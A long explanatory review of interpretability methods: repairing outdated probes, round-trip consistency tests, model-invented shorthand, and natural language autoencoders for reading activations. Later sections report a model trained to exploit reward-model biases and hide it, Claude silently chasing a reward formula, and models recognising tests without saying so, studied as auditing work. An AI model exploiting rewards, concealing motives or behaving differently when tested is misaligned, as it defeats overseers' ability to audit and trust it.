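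In a separate set of 216 tests, 111 probes needed repair, and a map fitted without labels repaired all of them. A probe counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or exceeded 0.70, which is a fairly low threshold, but recovery was often much better. For personal data, repaired probes reached 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Random rotations and maps fitted on mismatched pairs of texts made the probes worse, so the repair required correctly paired texts.

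Comparing the weights of the old probe with those of a newly trained one, a common shortcut, doesn't show whether the old probe still works. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* includes models with emergent misalignment, which misbehave broadly after training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice. In Llama 3.3 70B, the old and new truth directions had a cosine similarity of 0.58, an angle of about 55 degrees. Yet the old probes showed at least as large a shift of harmful falsehoods towards "true" as the new ones did.

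Sometimes the code is lost, and no map can recover it. When Dingeto trained models to bring their activations closer to reconstructions of those activations, both old and newly trained probes failed. In another experiment, Dingeto trained Pythia-160M with an extra objective that kept chosen words easy for a linear probe to read, then continued training without it. Within 2,000 steps, newly trained probes' accuracy at identifying a recent word fell from 99% to 17%. Training a new probe therefore helps distinguish a moved code from a lost one, although the new probe's failure shows only that the information is no longer linearly readable.

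### Which differences to ignore

Whether a code counts as "the same" after a change depends on which transformations researchers undo before comparing. If they undo none, a harmless rotation looks like a new code, but if they undo too many, they miss changes that matter.

| Transformation allowed | What has to stay the same | What can change unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Every number in the activation | How later layers use the code |
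| Rotation | Distances and angles | Which concept has which code, if the arrangement is symmetric |
| Invertible affine map | Whether a linear probe can separate two groups | The strength of a property, which can shrink until the model hardly responds to it |
| Any one-to-one map | Whether different items have different codes | Almost everything, including the difference between a trained and an untrained model |

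In the two-dimensional example, a 180-degree rotation swaps true city statements with false number statements, and false city statements with true number statements. The arrangement of the four points still looks the same. A researcher can detect the swap by comparing the activations text by text, but not by comparing only the two collections of activations as wholes.

Pairing by text is risky because it assumes that the model still treats each text as it did before. If a researcher fits a map between Gemma's activations before and after the chakra conversation using only questions about chakras, the map could undo the reversal in the probe's readings. The probe would then seem repaired even though the model had changed its answers. Fitting the map on general science questions, whose answers hardly changed, and testing it on the chakra questions is less likely to hide the reversal.

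The choice also depends on what has to read the code. An auditor with activations from both versions of a model can undo an affine map between them, but a probe that isn't updated can't. In the reversal curse, a researcher might find a map from Mary Stone's object code to her subject code. The codes would then be equivalent for the researcher, but the model could use what it learned about her in both roles only if its own layers applied such a map.

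## Testing whether a model reads its own words as it wrote them

Probes need access to a model's activations, which the developers of many leading models don't provide. Outsiders can still run a text-only version of the test, in which a fresh copy of a model has to work out what another copy's words stood for. When the fresh copy gets it wrong, the text may have left something out, the model may have made a one-off mistake, or it may use words differently when reading than when writing.

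### From a number to a word and back

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) ran this loop on expressions of probability. They gave a model a number from 0 to 100 and asked for the word or short phrase that best describes that probability. In a separate query, they gave the model its own phrase and asked what number it represents. If a model turns 20 into "unlikely" and then "unlikely" into 25, the round-trip error is 5. For each of 19 models, they drew 30 numbers at random, ran the loop five times on each number, and averaged the 150 errors.

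Some error is unavoidable, because a model has fewer phrases for probabilities than there are numbers. Suppose a model uses five phrases, each covering an equal part of the scale, and reads each phrase as the midpoint of its part: 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90. Every number between 20 and 40 then comes back as 30. The errors in this bin are spread evenly from 0 to 10, so they average 5, and the same is true of the other four bins. With $k$ equal bins, each bin has width $100/k$ and the average error is a quarter of that width:

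$$\text{floor}(k) = \frac{1}{4} \cdot \frac{100}{k} = \frac{25}{k}$$

Petridis and his co-authors call this the quantization floor. If the starting numbers are spread evenly, no choice of $k$ values gives a lower average error. For $k = 1$ the floor is 25, which is the average error of a model that always comes back to 50, whatever the question.

The floor is only a rough guide to how much error is avoidable. The researchers set $k$ to the number of different values a model returned over all its trials. If a model returns 70 for "likely" on one trial and 75 on another, both values count. Inconsistent answers can therefore raise $k$ and make the floor too low.

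They also ran a permutation test to check whether the recovered numbers were related to the starting numbers. They shuffled which starting number each of a model's recovered numbers was paired with, then computed the average error again. The p-value is the share of 5,000 such shuffles with an average error at least as low as that of the real pairing. This accounts for which numbers a model tends to return. A model that returned 0 or 100 at random would have an average error of about 50, so an error of 27 would be evidence of a real connection, but the same error would not be evidence for a model that nearly always returned 50.

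The table gives results for nine of the 19 models.

| Model | Different values returned | Floor | Average error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.67 | 4.49 | below 0.0001 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.78 | 5.02 | below 0.0001 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.67 | 6.63 | below 0.0001 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 17 | 1.47 | 7.61 | below 0.0001 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.79 | 15.02 | below 0.0001 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.25 | 20.69 | below 0.0001 |
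| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.50 | 26.77 | below 0.0001 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 3.12 | 27.01 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 2.08 | 27.71 | 0.009 |

Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family. GPT-5.4 nano, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model all did worse than a model that always answers 50. Of these, only Mistral 7B was clearly indistinguishable from chance. Llama 3 8B was borderline, because its p-value was 0.009, which is not very surprising among 19 tests.

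A failed round trip doesn't necessarily come from an inconsistent code. GPT-5.4 nano, for example, erred mainly when turning phrases back into numbers. When another part of the study asked models to explain their estimates, it sometimes reversed the scale and once gave "impossible" a 90% chance, so it may have misread the instructions rather than the word.

Unstable wording doesn't always make the round trip inaccurate either. Gemma 4 8B used about three different phrases in five attempts at the same number, whereas GPT-5.4 nearly always used the same phrase. Gemma's error was still below 25, since different phrases can stand for similar numbers.

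As with the relabelled animals, swapping "likely" and "unlikely" in both steps would leave the score unchanged, but a comparison with people can reveal the swap. Petridis and colleagues asked the models to put numbers on eleven fixed expressions and compared the answers with a 1990 summary of 20 studies of human readers. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did but gave most of them higher numbers. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. Someone who reads "unlikely" in a model's answer will therefore tend to infer a lower probability than the model assigns to the word. A round trip within one model can't reveal this modest difference.

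### Running compression algorithms without a computer

Words like "likely" are vague, so it is debatable how much error should count as a failure. Lossless compression avoids this problem because each string has one correct compressed form under a given algorithm, and a decoder can recover the string exactly. *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2026) introduces a benchmark called RoundTripCodeEval, in which models have to work out what a compression program would output without running it.

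The simplest of its four algorithms, run-length encoding, replaces each run of identical characters with the character and a count, so "aaabbbcc" becomes "a3b3c2". LZW builds a dictionary of substrings that have already appeared. Arithmetic coding turns the whole string into one number between 0 and 1 by narrowing an interval with each character. Huffman coding gives frequent characters shorter bit sequences.

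For each of 250 inputs, a model has to predict either the compressed form or the original. It is given either the compression program or the decompression program, so in half of the tasks it has to work out the reverse of the program it was given. Maveli and her colleagues tested 15 models, which had 1 to 33 billion parameters and are far behind today's best. They counted a task as passed if at least one of the model's five attempts was exactly right.

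QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, performed best overall. When given the program for the required direction, it passed 57.6% of compression tasks and 53.2% of decompression tasks with run-length encoding. With arithmetic coding, it passed 27.6% and 2.3%, respectively. None of the 15 models produced a correct Huffman compression, but QwQ-32B passed 7.9% of the Huffman decompression tasks.

Maveli and colleagues report that models often pass the forward and backward tasks but fail the combined round trip, a failure the researchers attribute to mutually inconsistent internal representations. But they only give separate scores for each direction, not how often a model got both right on the same input. Their decompression tasks also start from the correct compressed string instead of the one the model wrote. The published scores therefore show that models are bad at both directions, and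 sometimes much worse at one, but not whether a model can read what it has written.

### Four outcomes and two error rates

To test whether a model reads its own words as it wrote them, a fresh copy of the model would have to decompress the string that the first copy produced. There are four possible outcomes.

| Compressed string | Original recovered | Original not recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Both steps worked | Decompression failed |
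| Wrong | Self-consistent error | Compression failed, and decompression may or may not have |

Suppose a model counts only the repeats after the first letter of each run, and writes "a2b2c1" for "aaabbbcc". If the fresh copy reads the counts in the same way, it restores "aaabbbcc", but an ordinary decompression program would return "aabbc". The error is self-consistent, so a test that compares only the original and restored strings would count it as a success.

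In the bottom right cell, a model might write "a3b2c2" by mistake, and the fresh copy might restore "aaabbcc". That is what "a3b2c2" means, so the model read its own string correctly and only made an error in writing it.

Failed round trips can also result from ordinary errors in the two steps. Suppose a model compresses 80% of inputs correctly and decompresses 80% of correct strings correctly. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, it will get both steps right on 64% of inputs. In general, if the two success rates are $p$ and $q$, the share of inputs on which both steps are right must satisfy

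$$\max(0,\; p + q - 1) \;\le\; \text{share} \;\le\; \min(p, q)$$

which is between 60% and 80% in this example. The share is highest when both steps fail on the same difficult inputs. On single attempts at run-length encoding, QwQ-32B was right 32.0% of the time in one direction and 26.1% in the other, so unrelated errors would leave it with about 8%. A very low round-trip score would not require any conflict between the way it compresses and the way it decompresses.

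Small errors also add up over a long string. A model that handles each character correctly 99% of the time will get a whole 100-character string right only 37% of the time. This fits the finding that nearly all the models failed at arithmetic coding on strings longer than 100 characters.

A recurring mismatch would be better evidence of inconsistency. If a model wrote "a2b2c1" on every attempt and a fresh copy always read it as "aabbc" instead of the original string, the model would be following one rule for writing and another for reading. Random slips would vary from attempt to attempt. If a model recovered the originals from its own wrong strings more often than a correct program did, that would be evidence that it has a stable code of its own. Both tests require researchers to keep the intermediate string as well as the final score.

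Maveli and colleagues also fine-tuned QwQ-32B on step-by-step explanations of correct runs. It then passed 78.6% of compression tasks with arithmetic coding but only 30.8% of decompression tasks, and it still failed every Huffman compression. They conclude that the model had learned to imitate the steps without learning how to reverse them. That may be right, but they had fewer than 100 training examples per algorithm. Decompression with arithmetic coding also needs more delicate calculations than compression does, so some of the imbalance could reflect the difficulty of the task. Asking the model to criticise and revise its answers helped in the first round and very little after that.

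### Writing an example and then judging it

In another kind of test, researchers ask a model to write something with a certain property, then ask a fresh copy of the model whether the result has it. No one needs to know the right answer. The test also resembles the common practice of having a model check its own draft.

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked models to write either an example or a non-example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme (an imperfect rhyme). In a separate query, they asked the same model whether what it had written was an example. Their incoherence score is twice the share of mismatches, so 0 means no mismatches and 1 is what random guessing would give. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, so about three in ten of their judgments conflicted with what they had been asked to write. Two reasoning models,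 o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did much better, scoring 0.03 and 0.04.

The researchers' opening example can be explained without their conclusion that models contain conflicting representations of the same idea. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and when asked, recognised that they didn't rhyme. Its explanation and judgment agreed, and only the writing failed. Similarly, people can often hear that they are singing out of tune without being able to correct it. The study's larger results also fit this pattern. Models defined 94.2% of concepts correctly, but even for those concepts, they failed 40% of the tasks that asked for an example under given constraints.

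In a second test, Mancoridis and colleagues had models write new questions related to one they had answered correctly, answer them, and grade the answers. They also asked for slightly wrong answers, in case a model approved everything. On the same scale from 0 to 1, the average was 0.62, compared with 0.22 in the first test. The models' ranking also changed. Gemini 2.0 went from 0.09 to 0.86, and o3-mini from 0.03 to 0.66. A model's consistency therefore depends a lot on what it is asked to write and judge. The second test may also penalise correct grading, because a model that accidentally writes a right answer when trying to write a wrong one will seem inconsistent when it grades that answer as right.

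Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, extended the method to 12 tests, 10 models and 491 concepts. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then has to answer the new question. To compare tests with different numbers of options, they adjust the agreement rate $C$ for the rate $c$ expected by chance:

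$$C_{\text{adj}} = \frac{C - c}{1 - c}$$

After adjusting for chance, an agreement rate of 80% becomes 0.60 on a yes-or-no test and 0.73 on a test with four options. Across all models, the adjusted score was 0.89 when a model had to give one valid example and then recognise it, but 0.60 when it had to list several. Mancoridis and Hitzig repeated 200 of the tests five times each. On average, 92% of a test's runs matched its majority outcome, so most outcomes were repeatable.

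They then compared consistency with medical safety, using a collection of language model mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The more consistent models reproduced more of these mistakes, even after adjusting for their accuracy on medical exam questions. They estimated that a 0.3 higher consistency score went with about 40% higher odds of reproducing a mistake. But within a given model, knowing which concepts it handled most consistently didn't help predict where it would make mistakes.

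One possible explanation is that a model with a wrong rule uses it both to write and to judge, so it misses its own mistakes. A less interesting one is that some models approve whatever they are shown, and so agree with themselves perfectly on any test where the expected answer is "yes". Asking for non-examples as well as examples, as the slant rhyme test does, helps to identify such models, but Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that more work is needed to separate this tendency from real consistency. With only ten models, the result also depends heavily on a few of them, and it was substantially weaker without one test, on answers with incomplete reasoning.

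### Detours through other languages

A model that knows a fact in English may get it wrong in Dutch. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, define consistency between languages as a round trip. Let $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ be the probabilities of the model's answers to an English question $x$. Let $\tilde{\pi}(\cdot \mid x)$ be the probabilities after a detour, in which a translator puts the question into Dutch, the model answers in Dutch, and a translator puts the answer back into English. The model is consistent on this question, with tolerance $\varepsilon$, if

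$$D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \tilde{\pi}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \le \varepsilon$$

where $D$ measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The same must hold for a detour that starts from Dutch. Because translation adds randomness, the definition allows one to sharpen or flatten the detour's probabilities before the comparison. A model that gives the same wrong answer in both languages is consistent by this definition, while a poor translator can make a consistent model appear inconsistent.

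Small changes in meaning can also build up over several round trips. In *ConsistencyChecker*, Hong, Yu and You (2025) had models translate an English paragraph into another language and back three times, then measured the similarity between the first and last English versions. Their results had a correlation above 0.7 with an established 2024 ranking of translation systems, even though their method used no reference translations. But a model that left the paragraph in English at every step would get a perfect score, just as the identity map does for images, so someone has to look at the intermediate text, as with compression.

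### Shorthand that models invent for themselves

In all of these tests, the model writes in a language or format that people designed. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, instead told models to compress text as much as possible for a reader that was "not human, but another equally intelligent LLM". The models could mix all human languages, emoji and mathematical symbols, as long as they kept all the information. The researchers call this shorthand BabelTele. In the BabelTele version of a Chinese court judgment about the sale of a flat, Greek letters stand for the parties and a house emoji stands for the flat, mixed with Chinese legal phrases and clipped English.

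This text is very unlike ordinary writing. Llama-3-8B's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it chooses between at each step, was 9.6 on the original passages, 11.3 on an ordinary summary, and 176.6 on the shorthand. University students answered fewer questions correctly from the shorthand than from the original, while Gemini 3.1 Pro remained highly accurate.

If the shorthand were a private code, a model should be especially good at reading its own. Zhu and her co-authors tested this by having six models read each other's shorthand and answer 214 multiple-choice questions about the original passages. The models had written the shorthand without seeing the questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the original text and for three of the six writers.

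| Reader | Original text | Written by GPT-5.4 | Written by Qwen | Written by Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.4 | 92.5 | 75.7 | 70.6 |
| Claude | 94.9 | 94.4 | 80.8 | 76.6 |
| Gemini | 97.2 | 93.5 | 85.5 | 77.1 |
| DeepSeek | 94.4 | 90.2 | 79.4 | 69.6 |
| Qwen | 94.4 | 92.5 | 74.3 | 70.1 |
| Kimi | 93.0 | 89.3 | 72.0 | 68.7 |

Qwen did worse on its own shorthand than four of the five other readers did, and Kimi did worse on its own than all five other readers did. Accuracy depended mainly on which model wrote the shorthand, and there was no sign that models had an advantage in reading their own. The writers compressed by different amounts, so some wrong answers probably occurred because the writer had left out information.

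Models could still share a code that people can't read, since they learn from much of the same text. In the court example, though, most of the symbols have recognisable meanings, and a patient reader with a dictionary could work out much of it. Low human accuracy under test conditions doesn't show whether a text is misleading or just hard to read.

Answering questions about a text is also easier than restoring it, because the questions cover only part of the content. *SemanticZip* (2026) tested a model on expanding shorthand back into full content in five cases. Shorthand made of plain keyboard characters preserved about four fifths of the content, weighted by importance, and shorthand with many emoji did worse. The paper recommends using shorthand only for predictable, low-risk material and leaving exact or safety-critical details unchanged. But predictable material is the easiest to guess,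 so a good score on it is weak evidence that the shorthand preserved the content.

The accuracy of restored text can also underestimate how well a model understood the compressed version. *Lossless Prompt Compression via Dictionary-Encoding and In-Context Learning* (2026) treats this accuracy as a lower bound on understanding, since a model may understand the compressed text fully and still make small errors when writing out the original. The bound holds only if the model can't guess the content.

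### From behaviour to internal codes

Behaviour can rule out some claims about a model. If a model reliably writes "unlikely" for a 20% chance but reads it as 40%, it doesn't use the word the same way when writing and reading, whatever its activations look like. It is harder to draw conclusions when the two numbers match.

A test that looks only at a model's chosen answers can miss competing answers that the model also rates as likely. In *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023) gave older OpenAI models number sequences with more than one valid continuation. For example, 1, 2, 4 could continue with 8 (doubling each time) or 7 (adding one more each time). The models were consistent across contexts 67% to 82% of the time on average, far more than chance. Yet they usually also gave significant probability to answers that were inconsistent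 with the ones they chose.

Even perfect agreement between reading and writing doesn't show that a model uses one internal code for both. It learns both skills from texts in which people use "unlikely" in much the same way, so two separate codes could each match human usage and therefore each other. Wang and Sun proposed that models similarly represent an entity separately as a subject and as an object, a separation exposed by a failure to generalise. With common words, a model sees so many examples of both uses that separate codes need not cause such a failure.

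To find out whether reading and writing share a code, researchers would have to intervene on the model's activations. They could look for a direction that raises the number a model gives when it reads "unlikely", then add that direction while the model is choosing a phrase for the number 20. If the model chooses a phrase for a higher probability, reading and writing probably share at least part of a code. If the phrase doesn't change, the model may have separate codes, or the direction may affect only how it writes numbers. As with truth directions, trying the intervention on another task, such as choosing between two bets, would help to distinguish these explanations.

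## Turning activations into text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English, then turns that text back into an activation. Unlike a probe, it isn't limited to one property that researchers choose in advance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the method in May 2026, and Anthropic uses it to examine new Claude models before release.

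### Three copies of one model

The researchers start with three copies of the same language model. The first is the target model, which they want to understand, and its weights never change. The second becomes the verbalizer, which writes an English text called an explanation, and the third becomes the reconstructor.

Each activation comes from one token at one layer, which in most of the Claude NLAs is about two thirds of the way through the model. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt to describe a vector, with a placeholder token where the vector belongs. The researchers insert the activation, multiplied by a constant, in place of the list of numbers that the model would normally look up for the placeholder. In open models they use a large constant, which they suspect lets the activation pass almost unchanged through the early layers to layers that can interpret it. The verbalizer then writes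 four or five snippets, one token at a time, without access to the text that the target model was reading.

The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the original activation came from. It reads the explanation inside another fixed prompt, and the researchers take its activation at the last token. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this activation comes from a model that has just read a description, while the target activation comes from a model partway through the original text. A learned affine map, like the ones that repair outdated probes, converts the reconstructor's activation into the target kind.

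### The reconstruction score

Let $h$ be the original activation, scaled to length 1, and $\hat{h}$ the rebuilt one. Training minimises the average of $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$. To report the result, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare this error with that of always guessing the mean activation $\bar{h}$, which gives the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

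Suppose the only two activations are $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$. Their mean is $(0,0)$, so guessing the mean gives an average squared error of 1. If the NLA rebuilds them as $(0.96, 0.28)$ and $(-0.8, 0.6)$, the squared errors are 0.08 and 0.40, which average 0.24, so the FVE is 0.76. Scored separately, the first activation would get 0.92 and the second 0.60, so we can tell little about any single explanation from an average FVE.

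FVE also depends on how varied the test activations are. If the same NLA had an average error of 0.24 on a set of very similar prompts, for which guessing the mean gives an error of only 0.1, its FVE would be −1.4. A high FVE on varied web text therefore doesn't guarantee that the reconstructions preserve, for example, the difference between two arithmetic problems that differ only in their numbers.

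### From summaries to rewards

An untrained copy of the target model is a poor verbalizer: it responds with nonsense because it has never received an activation from a deep layer in place of a token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut off texts at random points, record the target model's activation at the last token, and ask Claude Opus 4.5 which features of the text a language model would use to predict what comes next. One text about Korean history stops mid-name at "Annals of the Jos". Claude's summary mentions the historical style, the narrative of a political purge, and the need to complete the word "Joseon".

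They then train the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The verbalizer first learns to imitate Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking, which the researchers acknowledge introduces unknown biases.

After the warm start, the summaries are no longer needed. In each training step, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and the reconstructor turns each one into a vector. Suppose the errors between four of these vectors and the original activation are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write explanations like the first two and less likely to write ones like the last two. In the same step, the reconstructor is trained by supervised learning to produce the original activation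 from the explanations.

If accurate reconstruction were all that counted, the text could become unreadable. In early experiments without a warm start, some verbalizers began to write garbled text even as FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the reward:

$$-\log(\text{error}) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(V \,\|\, V_0)$$

Here $V$ is the distribution of texts that the verbalizer currently produces for the activation, and $V_0$ is the distribution it produced after the warm start. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $V$ has moved from $V_0$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) used $\beta = 0.01$.

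The penalty keeps the explanations close in style to the original summaries, which are in fluent English. It doesn't measure whether the explanations are true, and according to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an NLA that starts from implausible text can reach nearly the same reconstruction accuracy. Despite the penalty, writing quality declined during training, although tests found little evidence of hidden messages in the text.

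By the end of training, the NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps raised FVE by about the same amount. Training the NLA for Google's Gemma 3 27B from an FVE of 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips.

Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute. The Claude verbalizers write about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens. Some of that text may be unnecessary. *NLA explanations can be shortened* reports that a small length penalty made explanations of Qwen3-8B activations about 40% shorter with a fairly small loss of FVE.

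### A parallel attempt with weaker results

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit Chalnev with independently developing much the same method. Chalnev also trained a verbalizer and a reconstructor on activations from the middle layer of Qwen3-8B, using a warm start, a reconstruction reward and a penalty for drifting in style.

Chalnev's descriptions were specific enough to identify the activation they came from. When Chalnev turned each description back into a vector, the closest of 1,000 activations was the right one 95.7% of the time. But the details were often wrong. For a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, one description had Sarah giving away marbles.

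Linear probes on the activations did better than the descriptions on all six classification tasks that Chalnev tried. In another test, on problems such as "4 * 7 =", the descriptions never gave a correct two-digit answer, although a probe predicted the first digit perfectly. So the activations contained information that the descriptions left out. Chalnev concluded that the descriptions were mostly plausible guesses about the surrounding text.

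Even a correct answer in a description would not have shown that the target model had already computed it. If a verbalizer can recover the problem "4 * 7" from the activation, it can also work out 28 by itself.

### Known answers and hidden words

Nobody has a list of everything an activation encodes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their NLAs on five tasks where they knew something the activation should encode. Scores on all five rose during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly, as when Claude Opus 4.6's score on a classification task went from 83% to 86%. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the results show that the explanations contain correct information, but not that they reveal anything beyond the text.

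In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used copies of four open models that had learned to hint at a secret word without ever stating it. Each model had three copies, whose secret words were "moon", "ship" and "snow". The researchers gave all the copies the same prompts, which contained none of these words. The explanations named a copy's own secret word at 12% to 25% of token positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. Since the prompts were identical, the difference must have come from the activations.

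The verbalizers in this test worked on fine-tuned copies even though they had been trained only on the original models. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, likewise found that lightly fine-tuned models don't need a new NLA, although reconstruction became noticeably worse for the largest model. They also used NLAs to describe the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's, and these descriptions revealed most of the secret words.

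An explanation of a model's activations can help the model infer something that it fails to infer from the text. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess the age group of a blogger, the period in which a book was written, or the native language of someone writing in English. They removed documents that stated the answer and tried 32 wordings of each question. For almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate when it read explanations of its own activations than when it read the document.

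This suggests that Qwen's activations contain information about the author that the model can't readily report. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the information was also available in the text. But the verbalizer's extra training may have made it better than Qwen at inferring such attributes, in which case some of the improvement would come from the verbalizer's own inferences and not from Qwen's.

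### Changing an activation by editing its explanation

Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, researchers can edit an explanation and test the effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude ended the second line with "rabbit". The explanation of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that Claude had planned the rhyme before writing the second line.

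To test this, the researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" throughout the explanation. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to Claude's activation at the line break:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}, \qquad \Delta = \hat{h}_{\text{mouse}} - \hat{h}_{\text{rabbit}}$$

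Taking the difference cancels errors the two reconstructions share. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared from the endings, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one that ended with "a mouse in a house of a cat".

A stricter test is to replace the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited explanation. This had no effect on the rhyme in Opus 4.6. In Haiku 3.5, it consistently produced "mouse", with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The reconstruction can therefore be good enough to replace the original for this purpose, but whether it is seems to depend on the model and the layer.

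The edited text in the rhyme experiment contained the word "mouse", so the edit may have just made Claude more likely to write "mouse" without changing any plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Claude for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number and didn't mention the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd number.

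The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of an activation at the end of the formula, and added the resulting difference to that activation. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. The edit hadn't introduced the word "odd" or any number, so it must have affected something Claude used to choose its answer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as evidence that the explanation captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading. The added vector carries the content of the edit, so Claude may have reacted as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. The experiment shows that the activation influences the choice, but the activation could represent a belief, the task instructions or a tendency towards a certain answer. The result also depended on small details of the prompt and didn't replicate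 through Claude's public interface.

### Looking for a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs help find what is wrong with a model. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to be misaligned. Its training data included documents about an invented study of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

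In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an auditing agent, itself a Claude model, had to find the cause of a model's odd behaviour without access to the training data. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, saw chocolate in it, and found NLA explanations that described this as a known bias of reward models.

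Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the NLA on ordinary text that didn't include the invented study, but they built it from the misaligned model's weights, so the verbalizer may also have stored information about the study. This can help an auditor, but it makes it harder to tell whether the information came from the activation or from the verbalizer's weights.

The researchers also had an advantage that a real auditor might not have, because they placed the NLA at a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for biases of reward models. An NLA at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Even at the better layer, the NLA helped the agent explain the strange behaviours but not find significantly more of them.

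Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the NLA's explanations mentioned Russian well before the prompt contained anything related to Russia. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated answer, and they confirmed this by finding such examples in the training data.

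Such confirmation isn't always available, for example when Anthropic uses NLAs to look for signs that Claude recognises a test without mentioning it. The explanations showed such signs on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and in less than 1% of real conversations. These percentages depend partly on the procedure, which samples 50 tokens from each transcript and counts the transcript if any of the 50 explanations refers to a test.

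The readings also changed as expected when the researchers made prompts more realistic or steered Claude towards or away from the idea of being tested. But Šekrst and Geld point out that a representation of how artificial a prompt looks would change in the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using these percentages only to compare sets of conversations.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer limit. The researchers collected unexpected behaviours from ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to test what caused them. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this error in only 1 of 30.

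Another model then had to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour. NLAs didn't improve its predictions, and neither did sparse autoencoders or activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about activations. Explanations usually mentioned both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but a judge found an explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that changed it. An explanation can therefore help show what a model is representing without establishing why it does something.

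### Which claims are more often true

Explanations often contain false statements about the text. To see which kinds of claims are more reliable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract those that could be checked against the text, judge them, and sort them by specificity. The table uses examples from their passage about Korean history.

| Type of claim | Example | Reliability |
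|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text is about historical records of the Joseon dynasty | Most often supported by the text |
| Entity | The text mentions a historical figure named Jungjong | Less often than themes |
| Detail | The text contains a particular quotation | Less often than themes |

Most false claims were still related to the text. For example, one explanation included the false claim that the passage mentioned the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a real collection of historical records from the same dynasty.

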